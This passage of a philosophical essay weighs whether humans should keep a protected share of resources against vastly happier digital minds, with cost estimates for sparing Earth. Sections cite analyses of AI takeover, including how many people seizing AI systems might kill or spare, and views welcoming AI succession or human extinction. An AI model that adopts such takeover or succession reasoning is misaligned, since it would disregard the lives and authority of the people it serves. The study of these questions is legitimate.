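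The philosopher Bernard Williams replied to this objection in his lecture "The Human Prejudice", which Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, explains and defends. Williams thought that nothing matters from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view, but that human beings matter more *to us*. Critics usually say that rationality or the ability to feel should count instead of species, and Williams asked why those properties should. If they count because people care about them, then being human should count too, since people also care about that. If the critic answers that they are simply better, that judgement needs a standpoint outside human life, and Williams thought there wasn't one.

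Williams then imagined aliens who are wiser and better than we are and who conclude that the universe would improve without us. He thought that people who resisted them would do so out of loyalty to their species, much as a people might resist a conqueror who wanted to erase its culture. He suspected that critics of speciesism might feel bound to collaborate with the aliens. Super-beneficiaries closely resemble these aliens, except that humans would have built them.

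Grau reports two objections from the philosopher Julian Savulescu. The first is that racists could also treat race as a basic reason that needs no further defence. The second is that someone can think suffering is bad without believing in a cosmic order. Grau replies to the first that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work. Racists have usually either discriminated without giving reasons or invented bad ones, while people defend human rights openly and without any such excuse. The second objection is stronger, because we know from our own experience that pain is bad, and it's hard to see why a digital mind's pain should matter less.

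Williams shows that loyalty to humanity makes sense, but loyalty to a race can make sense too, and he knew well that group loyalties have caused violence. Whether a loyalty is acceptable depends largely on what it permits. Most people accept that a mother may save her own child before a stranger's, but not that she may take a stranger's kidney to do it. By the same standard, people may spend their own resources on human descendants, but they may not mistreat digital minds or claim a galaxy just to keep others out.

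Shulman and Bostrom compare favouring humans with the way states treat their citizens more generously than poorer foreigners. They also warn that similar claims of privilege have been used to excuse the oppression of many human groups. Basing the preference on social ties instead of species would avoid the resemblance to racism, but someone might have closer ties to a digital assistant than to a human stranger abroad. And if humans may favour humans, digital minds may favour their own kind, which leaves open how to divide what both groups want.

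Humanity could avoid that conflict by never creating the rival. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in 2010 that humans have reason to oppose creating beings with greater moral status, power or potential for well-being, because the claims of such beings could outweigh ours. Nobody wrongs a being by declining to create it, so any objection should come before the being exists.

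Few people will accept both halves of this argument. A utilitarian agrees that super-beneficiaries would be entitled to everything, but for the same reason thinks it would be a catastrophe not to create them. Someone who sees little value in creating happy beings can agree to not creating them, but often also believes in rights that would protect humans even if super-beneficiaries existed. A weaker version of the argument avoids this problem. Even if nobody violates anyone's rights, a digital majority could have a fair claim to votes, welfare payments and unowned resources, and humans could end up poor. That is a good reason to be careful about which minds to create and how many, but not to rule them all out.

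### Why people care whether humanity survives

Samuel Scheffler asked people to imagine living out their natural lives, knowing that the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after their deaths. He expected that many of their projects would seem pointless to them. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that humanity's survival matters more to us than our own in one sense, because we would find it harder to care about other things if humanity were about to disappear than if we were about to die. This is a conjecture about how people would react. It seems plausible for a cancer researcher, but less so for someone who mostly enjoys gardening and seeing friends.

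Greaves's review of a later book by Scheffler lists his four kinds of reason for caring about future generations: interest, love, valuation and reciprocity. Interest is the reason in the doomsday story, where the value of what people do now depends on others living later. Love means love of humanity itself, and valuation is the wish to see things like music and scholarship continue.

Some of these reasons could apply to digital successors. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that human-like robots could provide the continuing lives that give our own lives meaning. Such successors would be enough for a mathematician, whose theorems would be as useful to digital minds as to us, but not for a cancer researcher, whose work is for beings made of cells. They also wouldn't satisfy someone who loves humanity, because love is for a particular thing and doesn't transfer to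 something else with the same good qualities.

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two reasons for wanting the species to last. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. If only the number of lives mattered, it would make no difference whether trillions of people lived all at once and then died out, or the same number lived over millions of years. Frick thinks we have reason to keep humanity alive and flourishing, and that this doesn't commit us to making it as large as possible.

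Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, objects that the argument moves between valuing humans and valuing humanity. People can value the Great Sphinx without wanting more sphinxes, but humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees grow. The correction seems right, but it does little to weaken Frick's position. People can value a forest without wanting to cover the continent with trees. Similarly, valuing humanity gives a reason to have enough children to sustain it, but not to fill a galaxy with human bodies.

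Frick values humanity for things such as complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history. Suitably designed digital minds could have all of these, so to support keeping human beings, Frick also has to value humanity as the particular thing it is. That brings back the question of how much weight this should have against something much better.

Handfield thinks the main reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He argues that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending the species. If so, people in the far future may face a tragic choice between what they owe one another and what would be best overall.

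### The case for stepping aside

Shiller argues that once we can design artificial creatures that would live significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should bring about our own extinction to make room for them. He assumes that such creatures could be conscious, fall in love and write novels, so they need not resemble hedonium.

Shiller's argument starts from the belief, which most people share, that it's wrong to do great harm to future generations for a small gain of our own, for example by heating the climate. But climate policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations the people living on the hotter planet are people who would otherwise never have been born. The wrong therefore can't be that we make particular people worse off. Shiller says it must be that we choose a future with less well-being over one with more.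 Failing to give future generations much better lives, when this would take little sacrifice from us, is then the same kind of choice. Since human bodies need food and space that could support better lives, he concludes that the decent thing is to "have the grace to step out of the way".

One argument against replacing human beings is that preventing misery matters more than adding happiness. Someone who believes this can want to spare future people floods and famines without wanting to replace good lives with better ones. Shiller replies that nearly every large policy harms somebody in the far future, so we could hardly do anything unless benefits can make up for harms. His reply shows that benefits must count for something, but they could still count for less than harms.

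The argument also requires that people lose little by being replaced. If Scheffler is right, people who expected to be among the last humans might lose much of what makes their lives worthwhile. Shiller answers that they would have their artificial descendants for company. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether people could come to see these creatures as their children, which is more a question of psychology than of philosophy.

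Some people want to keep humans for the sake of diversity. Shiller replies that designed minds could be more varied, but he allows that we could keep a "token number" of humans in small communities. He therefore disagrees with Cohen and Frick less than the word "extinction" suggests, since neither gives a reason for human bodies to take up most of the universe.

Some people publicly welcome succession by machines. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, gave a talk called "AI Succession" in 2023. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable because no single authority governs humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power. He allowed that the successors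 might be augmented humans, and encouraged people to see the change as an achievement. His argument is a forecast, and even a correct forecast doesn't show that the outcome would be good or that the successors would feel anything.

Daniel Faggella, who founded the market research company Emerj, sets a higher standard. He hopes for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future in place of humanity. He held a symposium on the idea in San Francisco in June 2025. He opposes a race to build such a successor, and he thinks it must be conscious. His position therefore depends on finding a way to tell whether a machine is conscious, and on people agreeing about what is morally valuable.

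In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) divides views about extinction into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad, so a painless and voluntary decline would be no worse than carrying on. Further-loss views also count the loss of what would have come later. On pro-extinctionist views, the end of humanity would be an improvement. Someone with a further-loss view could still agree with Shiller if they thought the successors would carry on everything that mattered.

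### Dividing resources by group

A defender of humanity might also challenge how well-being is counted. In *Group prioritarianism* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), Hong tries to justify a share for humans using only facts about well-being, without appealing to rights or loyalty. The argument is meant for people who judge acts by their consequences and count only well-being as good.

Suppose that the resources for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much well-being. If making this swap once improves the world, repeating it until no humans are left improves it further. The total and average views both approve of the swap. So does prioritarianism, on which a benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off. If each life counts as the square root of its well-being, a human with 1 unit counts as 1, while the ten super-beneficiaries count as

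10 × √100 = 100.

The human's disadvantage shrinks from a thousandfold to a hundredfold, but the swap still goes ahead.

Hong's solution is to apply the curve to groups instead of individuals. The theory adds up the well-being in each group, puts each total through a curve *g* that flattens out as it rises, and adds the results:

value = *g*(well-being of super-beneficiaries) + *g*(well-being of humans).

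In one of Hong's examples, a new shopping centre would give 1,000 people one unit of well-being each but destroy the habitat of the last 100 polar bears, who have five units each. The people would gain 1,000 units and the bears would lose 500, yet many of us would spare the bears. Hong explains this as fairness to a badly off group.

Suppose super-beneficiaries get 1,000 times as much well-being from each unit of resources, and let *x* be the percentage of resources that goes to humans. With a square-root curve, the aim is to maximise

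√(1,000 × (100 − *x*)) + √*x*.

The maximum comes when super-beneficiaries have 1,000 times as much as humans, so *x* is about 0.1. Other curves give very different answers.

| Curve | Best share for humans |
|---|---|
| Square root of the group's well-being | 0.1% |
| Logarithm of the group's well-being | 50% |
| −1 ÷ the group's well-being | 97% |

Hong calculates the first two shares and leaves the choice of curve open. All three curves meet the basic requirement that extra well-being adds value, but less and less of it. The theory therefore gives a reason for humans to get something, but doesn't determine how much.

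The reason to keep humans can also be very weak. With the square-root curve, the best division has a value of 316.39, and a world with no humans has a value of 316.23, only 0.05% lower. According to the theory, getting rid of humanity would be better if it left super-beneficiaries slightly more than 0.2% better off than under the best division.

How people divide the population into groups matters just as much. If everyone belongs to one group, the theory becomes the total view, and if each individual is a group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism. If super-beneficiaries form ten equal groups instead of one, the human share falls from 0.1% to 0.01% on the square-root curve, and from 50% to 9% on the logarithmic one. Hong suggests counting a group only if membership helps to explain large differences in well-being, and checking the result against our judgements about fair distribution. That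 is a reasonable way to refine a theory, but someone who doubts that humans deserve a share can reject the grouping because it conflicts with their own judgements.

Hong adds a rule that worlds with different groups can't be compared, so that people can't improve the world just by splitting it into more groups. The rule also removes any reason to create super-beneficiaries, which is welcome. But it implies that oppressing bald people until they form a separate group doesn't make the world worse. It also seems to undermine the conclusion that replacing humanity would be bad, since a world without humans has one fewer group. Hong could reply that humanity would still count as a group because it once existed, which fits the rest of the theory, where past well-being matters. For example, the theory implies that if ancient Egyptians had a golden age, it is better to give a bar of chocolate to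 a non-Egyptian than to an equally well-off Egyptian today.

Hong also considers an unwelcome case in which a few royals live splendidly while an astronomically large population has lives barely worth living. If the masses have more well-being in total, the theory can imply that creating one more royal with a merely acceptable life is better than doubling the well-being of everyone else. Hong is prepared to accept this for the sake of human survival, because a theory that always put the masses first might require humans to give everything to insects.

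### Bodies, persons, minds or values?

People who want to save humanity may be trying to save different things. Finneron-Burns illustrates this with imaginary cases, including a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason and a future in which everybody has uploaded their mind (copied it from their brain into a computer). The table shows what would remain in some futures like these.

| Future | Human bodies | People alive today | Minds like ours | What we value |
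|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uploads and survives the change | No | Yes | Yes | Most of it |
| Everyone uploads, but computers hold only copies | No | No | Yes | Most of it |
| Designed minds that love our art and share our morals replace us | No | No | Perhaps | Most of it |
| A virus destroys human reason | Yes | Perhaps | No | Very little |
| Hedonium replaces everyone | No | No | No | Only pleasure |

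Rights protect the people alive today, and Frick's list of valuable capacities mostly supports keeping minds like ours. Only loyalty to the species, or attachment to it as a particular thing, gives much reason to keep human bodies. Finneron-Burns quotes Bostrom's view that we have no reason to think the biological concept of a species "tracks what we have reason to value". The philosopher Toby Ord similarly says that "humanity" should include any new moral agents we create.

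Finneron-Burns disagrees with both and defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. On this account, a future of intelligent machines without humans is no better than one in which humans die out and nothing replaces them. Williams's idea that we feel kinship with our own kind could explain why bodies matter to us, but someone could grieve for the last human and still be glad that friendship and music continued. Neither this kinship nor a definition of "humanity" shows that a world full of friendship and music is no better than an empty one.

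Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive being uploaded. On psychological accounts, a person survives if their memories, character and intentions carry on in the right way, so an upload might be the same person. On biological accounts, a person is a living animal and dies when the animal does. If the scan left the brain intact, a woman would get up from the scanner while a digital woman remembered the same childhood, and the two would soon have different thoughts. They can't both be the original, because they are not the same as each other. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity isn't what matters in such cases, and that having a successor with enough psychological continuity is about as good as ordinary survival. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one.

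If uploading preserves the person, a civilisation could keep everyone alive without their bodies, as digital minds that use much less energy. The right to life would no longer be a reason to set aside resources for bodies. People would still have a right to refuse, because forcing someone out of their body violates their control over it even if they survive. Some would refuse because they valued physical achievements, pregnancy or simply the body they had.

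If uploading only makes a copy, a civilisation that persuaded everyone to upload, and destroyed their brains in the process, would have killed them all. No experiment could reveal the mistake, because the copies would remember agreeing to the procedure and sincerely report that it had worked. Whether the copies are the original people matters enormously to people deciding whether to upload, but it hardly matters on the total view, because the copies' lives add just as much well-being either way.

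They might not have to take the risk. Suppose a man expects another 40 years in his body, or 1,000 years as an upload if he survives the scan. Considering only the expected length of his own life, he should upload now if his chance of surviving the scan is above

40 ÷ 1,000 = 4%.

But if the technology allows it, he is better off living out his 40 years and having the scan at the very end, when he has almost no life left to lose. A society could follow the same policy, and nobody would lose decades of life because of a mistaken theory of personal identity. The society would still have to decide whether any of its children should be born with human bodies.

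Keeping human values might be one way to keep human beings. Many people today value human bodies, including their children's, and want there to be dancers, athletes and babies after they die. Successors who shared these values would keep some humans for that reason, even if they didn't need bodies themselves. But present values include cruelty and prejudice as well as love, and people have often been glad that their ancestors' values didn't last. Successors who could revise their values might improve on ours, or might stop caring about human bodies.

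## How much of the universe would it take to keep human bodies?

People might want to keep human bodies because they respect rights, feel loyal to the species or love babies and dancers. The share of the universe this would take depends on how large a human reserve they want, and the plausible sizes differ by a factor of more than 10²³.

The smallest reserve would be a set of space habitats for the eight billion people alive today. The habitats would need 80 trillion watts of sunlight, or 10,000 watts per person, which is enough for synthetic food, air and heating. A more generous reserve would leave Earth as it is, with its oceans and wildlife. People could also keep a whole star system, such as our own, or the Milky Way, which Bostrom has suggested sparing. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) estimates the starlight available at each scale, up to 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts for the affectable universe.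 The table combines those estimates with Newberry's figure of 20 watts per digital mind.

| Reserve | Starlight it needs | Share of a larger whole | Share of all reachable starlight | Digital minds the same light could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitats for eight billion people | 8 × 10¹³ W | One part in 5 trillion of the Sun's output | 2 × 10⁻³³ | 4 × 10¹² |
| Earth left as it is | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | One part in 2 billion of the Sun's output | 4 × 10⁻³⁰ | 8.5 × 10¹⁵ |
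| The Solar System | 4 × 10²⁶ W | One part in 100 billion of the Milky Way's output | 10⁻²⁰ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ W | One of about 20 billion reachable galaxies | 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10³⁶ |

The Milky Way has a larger share of the light than of the galaxies because it is much brighter than average.

Leaving Earth as it is takes about 2,000 times as much sunlight as housing the same people in habitats would. The sunlight that reaches Earth is a tiny share of the Sun's output, but it could run about a million digital minds for each person alive.

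*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns against assuming that anyone will make a sacrifice just because it is small. If AI systems enclosed the Sun in solar collectors, they would lose 0.000000045% of its light by leaving a gap for Earth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give away $77 for goals that don't interest him. The small size of the sacrifice matters only to someone who already cares at least a little about people on Earth.

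### Earth's mass and the Sun's

Earth could also be used as building material. Its mass is 5.97 × 10²⁴ kilograms, according to the University of Rochester's list of planetary masses, or about half the total for Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars. A civilisation that needed rock and metal for its computers would give up about half of the Solar System's most convenient supply if it spared Earth. But Earth has only 0.2% of the mass of all eight planets, and the Sun is about 333,000 times as massive as Earth. Sparing Earth is a serious loss only while builders can't get the material they need from the giant planets, the Sun or other stars.

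The forum essay *On Eating the Sun* argues that mass matters more than sunlight for computing. A computer's theoretical top speed is proportional to the energy it contains, nearly all of which is in the form of mass, and a reversible computer can run without using that energy up. Almost all the mass within four light years is in the Sun. The essay predicts that advanced AI will turn at least half of the Sun into machines within 10,000 years.

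If that is right, leaving Earth under its natural Sun means giving up the mass of a whole star, not just the one part in two billion of its light that reaches Earth. Most of this loss arises because the Sun is an inefficient way to light Earth. Artificial lights powered by hydrogen fusion could provide the same amount of light using about 270 kilograms of hydrogen a second. People who wanted only a habitable Earth could therefore accept a replica that left almost all of those resources for others. Those who wanted the real Sun would need a whole star, though even that is a tiny part of what a civilisation could reach.

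### Why a short delay costs more than a star

The largest cost of sparing Earth may be the time it takes. Space is expanding faster and faster, so a probe can chase a distant galaxy forever without catching it. According to Ord, the farthest galaxies that something leaving today at the speed of light could ever reach are now 16.5 billion light years away. Each year of waiting brings that limit about one light year closer. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share of the affectable universe lost each year is about

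3 ÷ 16.5 billion = 1 part in 5.5 billion.

Ord estimates that each year of delay puts about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach, or three galaxies. The proportion is nearly the same for slower probes, although probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach only an eighth as many galaxies. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies, and a billion years about 20%. After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would remain within reach.

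Based on these shares, a year's delay loses about 5 × 10¹⁹ times as much as giving up Earth's sunlight. Reserving the Solar System loses as much as a delay of about two thousandths of a second, and reserving the Milky Way loses as much as a five-year delay.

The comparison treats every galaxy as equally useful, which overstates the value of the galaxies that become unreachable, since probes would have reached those last. Ord calculates that probes travelling at the speed of light could get to half the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion. By the time they reached the edge, stars like the Sun would have burned out, though smaller ones would still be shining. A civilisation that lived on starlight would therefore lose less than a full galaxy's worth of energy for each galaxy it missed. A civilisation that could use mass would lose nearly the full amount, because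 stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy.

### How long would sparing Earth take?

Keeping human bodies would put galaxies out of reach only if it slowed the expansion, and launching probes may take surprisingly little energy. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) designed a probe to carry a 30-gram machine that could copy itself from local materials. Launchers in space would accelerate the probe, so it would need fuel only to slow down. They calculated that about six hours of the Sun's output could start the colonisation of the whole reachable universe. Leaving Earth its sunlight would lengthen those six hours by 10 microseconds.

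Building the solar collectors and launchers would take much longer. In the comments on *On Eating the Sun*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out that even if the energy estimate is a hundred times too low, the launch would need only about a month of sunlight. He thinks the bottleneck is dismantling Mercury for materials. Builders in a hurry might prefer to start on Earth, which already has factories and mines, and let their waste heat boil the oceans. Protecting Earth could then mean starting more slowly on the Moon or Mercury.

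In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt considers how many people would survive if AI systems seized power, and estimates the resources needed to keep them alive. Moving people into shelters would probably delay the AI systems' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, so they would lose well under a billionth of all the resources they could eventually reach. Keeping Earth habitable would take more, but probably still less than a billionth. In a related discussion, Greenblatt put the delay from sparing Earth at under three years and probably under one. Scanning everyone's brain and keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth.

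These figures fit Ord's rate. Three years of delay loses 0.6 billionths of the affectable universe, and about two days loses a trillionth. Greenblatt estimated that later giving humans a whole star would take far less than 10⁻²⁰ of all resources. That is lower than the table's figure, which is based on light, but if we count stars instead, one star is only about one part in 10²² of the total.

The length of the delay is a guess, since nobody has designed the factories, and Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and speculative. But the conclusion doesn't depend on an accurate estimate, because even a delay of a thousand years would lose only 0.00002% of the galaxies.

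The loss from delay depends on how patient a civilisation is. If it cares 1% less about whatever happens a year later, a year's delay loses it 1% of the total value, about 50 million times as much as on Ord's figures. Competition can also increase the loss. A group that pauses to build shelters while its rivals race ahead may lose most of its territory to them, even though the galaxies are still within reach. Greenblatt adds that human organisations rarely act on tiny priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work, and that AI systems might fail to do so too.

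A delay can also be worthwhile. Ord notes that a year of waiting need only raise the chance of success, or the quality of what people do in each galaxy, by one part in five billion. In the earlier example, where digital minds had a 1% chance of being conscious, finding out for certain raised the expected yield by about one part in 10,000 on a linear view. Even that gain would justify waiting about 500,000 years for the answer.

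### Three galaxies a year

A tiny share of the universe still contains an enormous number of stars. In the discussion of *On Eating the Sun*, one commenter calculated that a two-year delay would lose 200 galaxies containing 80 trillion stars. The commenter doubted that letting the Amish have the real Sun, instead of a replica that looked the same to them, justified losing them.

The commenter's percentage, 0.00000004%, matches Ord's rate, but the commenter's number of galaxies is too high. We would lose about six galaxies in two years, with perhaps three trillion stars in total. The higher figure probably comes from applying the percentage to all the galaxies we can see, but over 95% of those are already out of reach. Three trillion stars is still almost 400 for every person alive. At 20 watts per digital mind, six average galaxies could run about 6 × 10³⁵ minds at once.

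Another commenter replied by imagining a hugely unpopular health policy that would improve health by 0.00000004% but need a world dictatorship to enforce it. In a population of eight billion, that improvement is equivalent to saving about three lives. Few people would want the dictatorship, though each of those deaths would be a tragedy. The first commenter thought the comparison unfair because three lives are few beside the losses in ordinary political compromises, whereas nobody has ever had anything worth 80 trillion stars. The two commenters disagree about whether shares or absolute losses matter morally, which arithmetic can't settle.

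After reading Greenblatt's estimate of the energy needed to launch the probes, the commenter who had worried about lost galaxies did agree that nobody would need to dismantle the Sun to avoid losing them, because the probes could leave first.

### If dark energy is fading

Ord derives his limits by assuming that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, has the same density everywhere and always. Evidence that it changes has grown since 2021. According to *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, a new catalogue of exploding stars supports earlier signs of this from galaxy surveys. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, find compelling evidence that dark energy is decaying. In one model, they find a 93.8% preference for a transition that might eventually make the universe collapse.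 Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls a collapse a remote possibility.

The change in dark energy could also be an illusion. Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026), in *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, simulated universes with constant dark energy and uneven matter. One of their 20 simulated observers measured a change consistent with the one real surveys have found, so an illusion is possible but unlikely.

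If the expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no fixed limit on how many galaxies a civilisation could reach, but a delay would still waste starlight. The Sun has about five billion years left, so each year of waiting wastes about one part in five billion of its remaining light, roughly the same proportion as on Ord's figures. If the universe were going to collapse in 50 billion years, a year's delay would reduce what a civilisation could achieve by a few parts in 50 billion. A three-year delay would therefore lose very little in any of these cases, but the number of reachable galaxies could be very different from 20 billion.

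### What if people in human bodies settled everywhere?

So far, digital minds have had nearly everything. Now suppose that people with human bodies settle every reachable galaxy and use all the energy there. Let *R* be the number of times more well-being that a designed mind gets from a joule than a human body does, counting both its lower energy use and its better moods. The embodied civilisation achieves 1/*R* of the well-being that designed minds could have had, so the share it forgoes is

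1 − 1/*R*.

If a share *h* of the energy goes to human bodies, the loss is *h* × (1 − 1/*R*), so when *h* is small, the loss is small whatever *R* is. For a fully embodied civilisation, *h* is 1 and the loss depends only on *R*.

| *R* | Example | Share of well-being forgone | Galaxies of designed minds with as much well-being as 20 billion galaxies of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A modest advantage | 50% | 10 billion |
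| 5 | Computers only match the brain, and moods are equal | 80% | 4 billion |
| 120 | Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, with equal moods | 99.2% | 170 million |
| 4,000 | The same energy use, with human moods at +3 and digital ones at +100 | 99.98% | 5 million |

Forgoing 80% is as bad as waiting ten billion years before sending out the first probe. Someone who objects to a three-year delay because it loses galaxies should object over a billion times as strongly to forgoing 80%, even if computers never become more efficient than brains.

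The formula measures lost well-being, which only on a linear view is the same as how much worse the future would be. It also assumes that the designed minds feel something. If they don't, *R* is zero, the formula no longer applies, and filling the universe with people loses no well-being.

The advantage could also grow with time. Ord notes that the minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls as the universe cools. In 500 billion years, the background temperature could be a trillionth of what it is now, allowing up to a trillion times as much computation from the same energy. Human bodies would still need to be warm. Hardware might never work reliably at such temperatures, and some physicists dispute that waiting would help. Even if waiting did help, the share given up in Shulman and Bostrom's example could rise only from 99.2% to almost 100%.

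Transporting human bodies would take less of the universe than one might expect. Armstrong and Sandberg say that a ship carrying human couples, life support and a factory would weigh thousands of tonnes. At 3,000 tonnes, it would be 100 million times as heavy as their 30-gram machine. If launch energy rises in proportion, the launches would need almost 70,000 years of sunlight instead of six hours. Waiting that long would put only about 0.001% of the galaxies out of reach. Ord warns that such journeys, which take millions of years or more, would be especially hard for people of flesh and blood. But the small machines could travel without people, build habitats on arrival and, if anyone learned how, grow the first inhabitants from stored genetic information.

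### How a small reserve could take over everything

Steady population growth from any starting point could eventually leave humans needing all the energy there is, even if nobody chose an embodied civilisation. The table shows how long a population starting at eight billion would take to need all the light at each scale, if everyone used 10,000 watts. The rows that give family size are based on every child growing up to have children and on generations being 30 years apart.

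| Growth | Sunlight reaching Earth | The Sun's whole output | The Milky Way | The affectable universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 770 years | 2,900 years | 5,500 years | 7,600 years |
| 2.2 children per couple | 2,400 years | 9,200 years | 17,000 years | 24,000 years |
| 2.02 children per couple | 23,000 years | 88,000 years | 160,000 years | 230,000 years |

The Sun emits more than two billion times as much energy as Earth receives from it, but a population growing at 1% a year would go from using all of Earth's share to using the Sun's whole output in only about 2,200 years. Even if one couple in fifty had a third child and all the others had two, the population would need the Sun's whole output within 90,000 years.

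People couldn't spread that fast, because even light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. A region that has expanded at the speed of light for *t* years grows by a fraction 3 ÷ *t* of its volume each year. After 10,000 years, that is 0.03% a year, so even humans who owned everything in reach would have to slow their population growth or become poorer. People in a small reserve would therefore face the same limit on births, but earlier.

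Falling birth rates don't necessarily remove this worry, because a minority can keep growing while the average falls. One critic of *On Eating the Sun* points out that natural selection on Earth favours the groups that most want to have children there. Suppose that one person in a thousand belongs to a community that grows by 1% a year, while the rest of the population stays the same size. If the community's children keep its customs, it will be as large as the rest of humanity in about 700 years, and the total population's growth rate will then approach 1% a year.

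The reserve's definition therefore matters more than its initial size. If everyone born with a human body is entitled to 10,000 watts, a reserve that starts at one part in five trillion of the Sun's output can grow as the population rises, until nothing is left for other minds. A fixed total for all humans prevents this, but each person's share will shrink if the population keeps rising.

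## Should humans have a protected share, and would it last?

Several writers who take hedonium seriously have proposed a human reserve of fixed size because it would use very little of the universe. They disagree greatly about how large it should be.

Bostrom made his proposal in 2014, while considering an AI whose goal is to do whatever is morally right. If hedonistic utilitarianism were true, the AI would turn everything it could reach into hedonium, probably killing everybody. Bostrom preferred to set aside a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and animals could thrive for billions of years while the AI turned the other galaxies into hedonium.

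Pearce suggests a utilitronium shockwave that spares an island or archipelago of minds living on gradients of bliss. He calls this theoretically inelegant but thinks it could work in practice, because most people who refused to become utilitronium wouldn't care what happened to lifeless matter elsewhere. That indifference is easier to expect for matter nobody can see, such as a rock on the far side of the Moon. If only Earth were spared, people would watch the stars go dark as machines enclosed them. Sparing the Milky Way would largely avoid this, since it contains nearly everything visible to the naked eye in the night sky.

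Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: give all resources to humans, give them all to super-beneficiaries, or give super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. On the total view, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human perspective, they think it may be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything, because an economy of digital minds would be so rich. Each side should therefore be glad to give up some chance of getting everything for a better chance of the third policy.

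### Is a ten-thousandth really 90% as good?

Mathers points out that Shulman and Bostrom never explain where the 90% comes from. Presumably they think that extra wealth matters less and less to people who are already very rich. But Mathers notes that in *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom thought advanced technology might offer people new and expensive ways to live better.

A logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to a person, gives almost exactly their figure. Zero on this scale is 10,000 watts of sunlight per person, enough for a modest life in a space habitat, and 100% is one person's share of all reachable starlight if it were split equally among eight billion people.

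| Proposal | Share of reachable starlight | Light per person | Value to humans on this scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce's island, if it is only Earth | 4 × 10⁻³⁰ | 21 million watts | 10% |
| Bostrom's Milky Way | 10⁻⁹ | 13 Suns | 72% |
| Shulman and Bostrom's split | 0.01% | 1.3 million Suns | 88% |

The scale probably understates how content most people would be with a small reserve, since few would think that life on a peaceful, healthy Earth was only 10% as good as life could be. But for someone who wanted as many human beings as possible, 0.01% of the resources would have 0.01% of the value, so the split would be a terrible deal.

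Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01% is only an illustration. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) lists three possible minimum levels, with a weaker case for each larger one. At the lowest level, everyone should have access to a fantastically good life. At the second, each person might also get a quadrillionth of the accessible universe, or 0.0008% in total for eight billion people. The highest would give present-day humanity control of a significant fraction, such as 10%. With a 10% share, a strict maximiser would lose a thousand times as much as under the 0.01% split, but the value for humans would rise by only nine percentage points on the logarithmic scale.

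### What the rest of the universe can't excuse

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objects to the idea that a reserve is acceptable because it is a small fraction of the whole. He imagines Bostrom writing the last piece of code that decides between a universe of hedonium and one that also has a Milky Way preserve. The two futures differ only in the Milky Way, so Häggström thinks the other galaxies are irrelevant to the choice. The preserve might hold 10²⁴ beings who thrive for trillions of years, whereas without it the galaxy might hold 10⁴⁵ even happier beings. Choosing the preserve would then be many orders of magnitude worse than every other immoral act in history.

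Häggström compares the argument about fractions to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. Bostrom had written that someone could prefer the preserve and still place great weight on morality, and Häggström doesn't see how. He admits he shares Bostrom's preference and might give in to the argument about fractions if the decision were his.

If classical utilitarianism is true, as Bostrom's scenario supposes, Häggström is right. The theory is linear, so the value the Milky Way adds doesn't depend on how full the other galaxies are.

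The comparison with murder is less convincing to anyone who isn't a utilitarian, because leaving the 10⁴⁵ beings uncreated kills nobody, whereas making hedonium in Bostrom's scenario requires killing people. People's rights are a strong reason to keep a reserve, but not one the size of a galaxy. Earth receives so little of the galaxy's light that, on Häggström's numbers, sparing only Earth would prevent about 4 × 10²⁴ lives instead of 10⁴⁵. That is still 500 trillion lives for each person alive, so a strict utilitarian would object to even the smallest reserve.

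### Uncertainty, favouritism and bargaining

Nobody has to decide as if one moral theory were certainly true. Suppose a planner is 99% confident in the total view and 1% confident in a view that cares only about humans, and scores each policy from 0 to 1 on both. The total view gives 0 to the all-human policy, 1 to the policy with no humans and 0.9999 to the split. The human-centred view gives them 1, 0 and 0.9. The policy with no humans has an expected score of 0.99, while the split has

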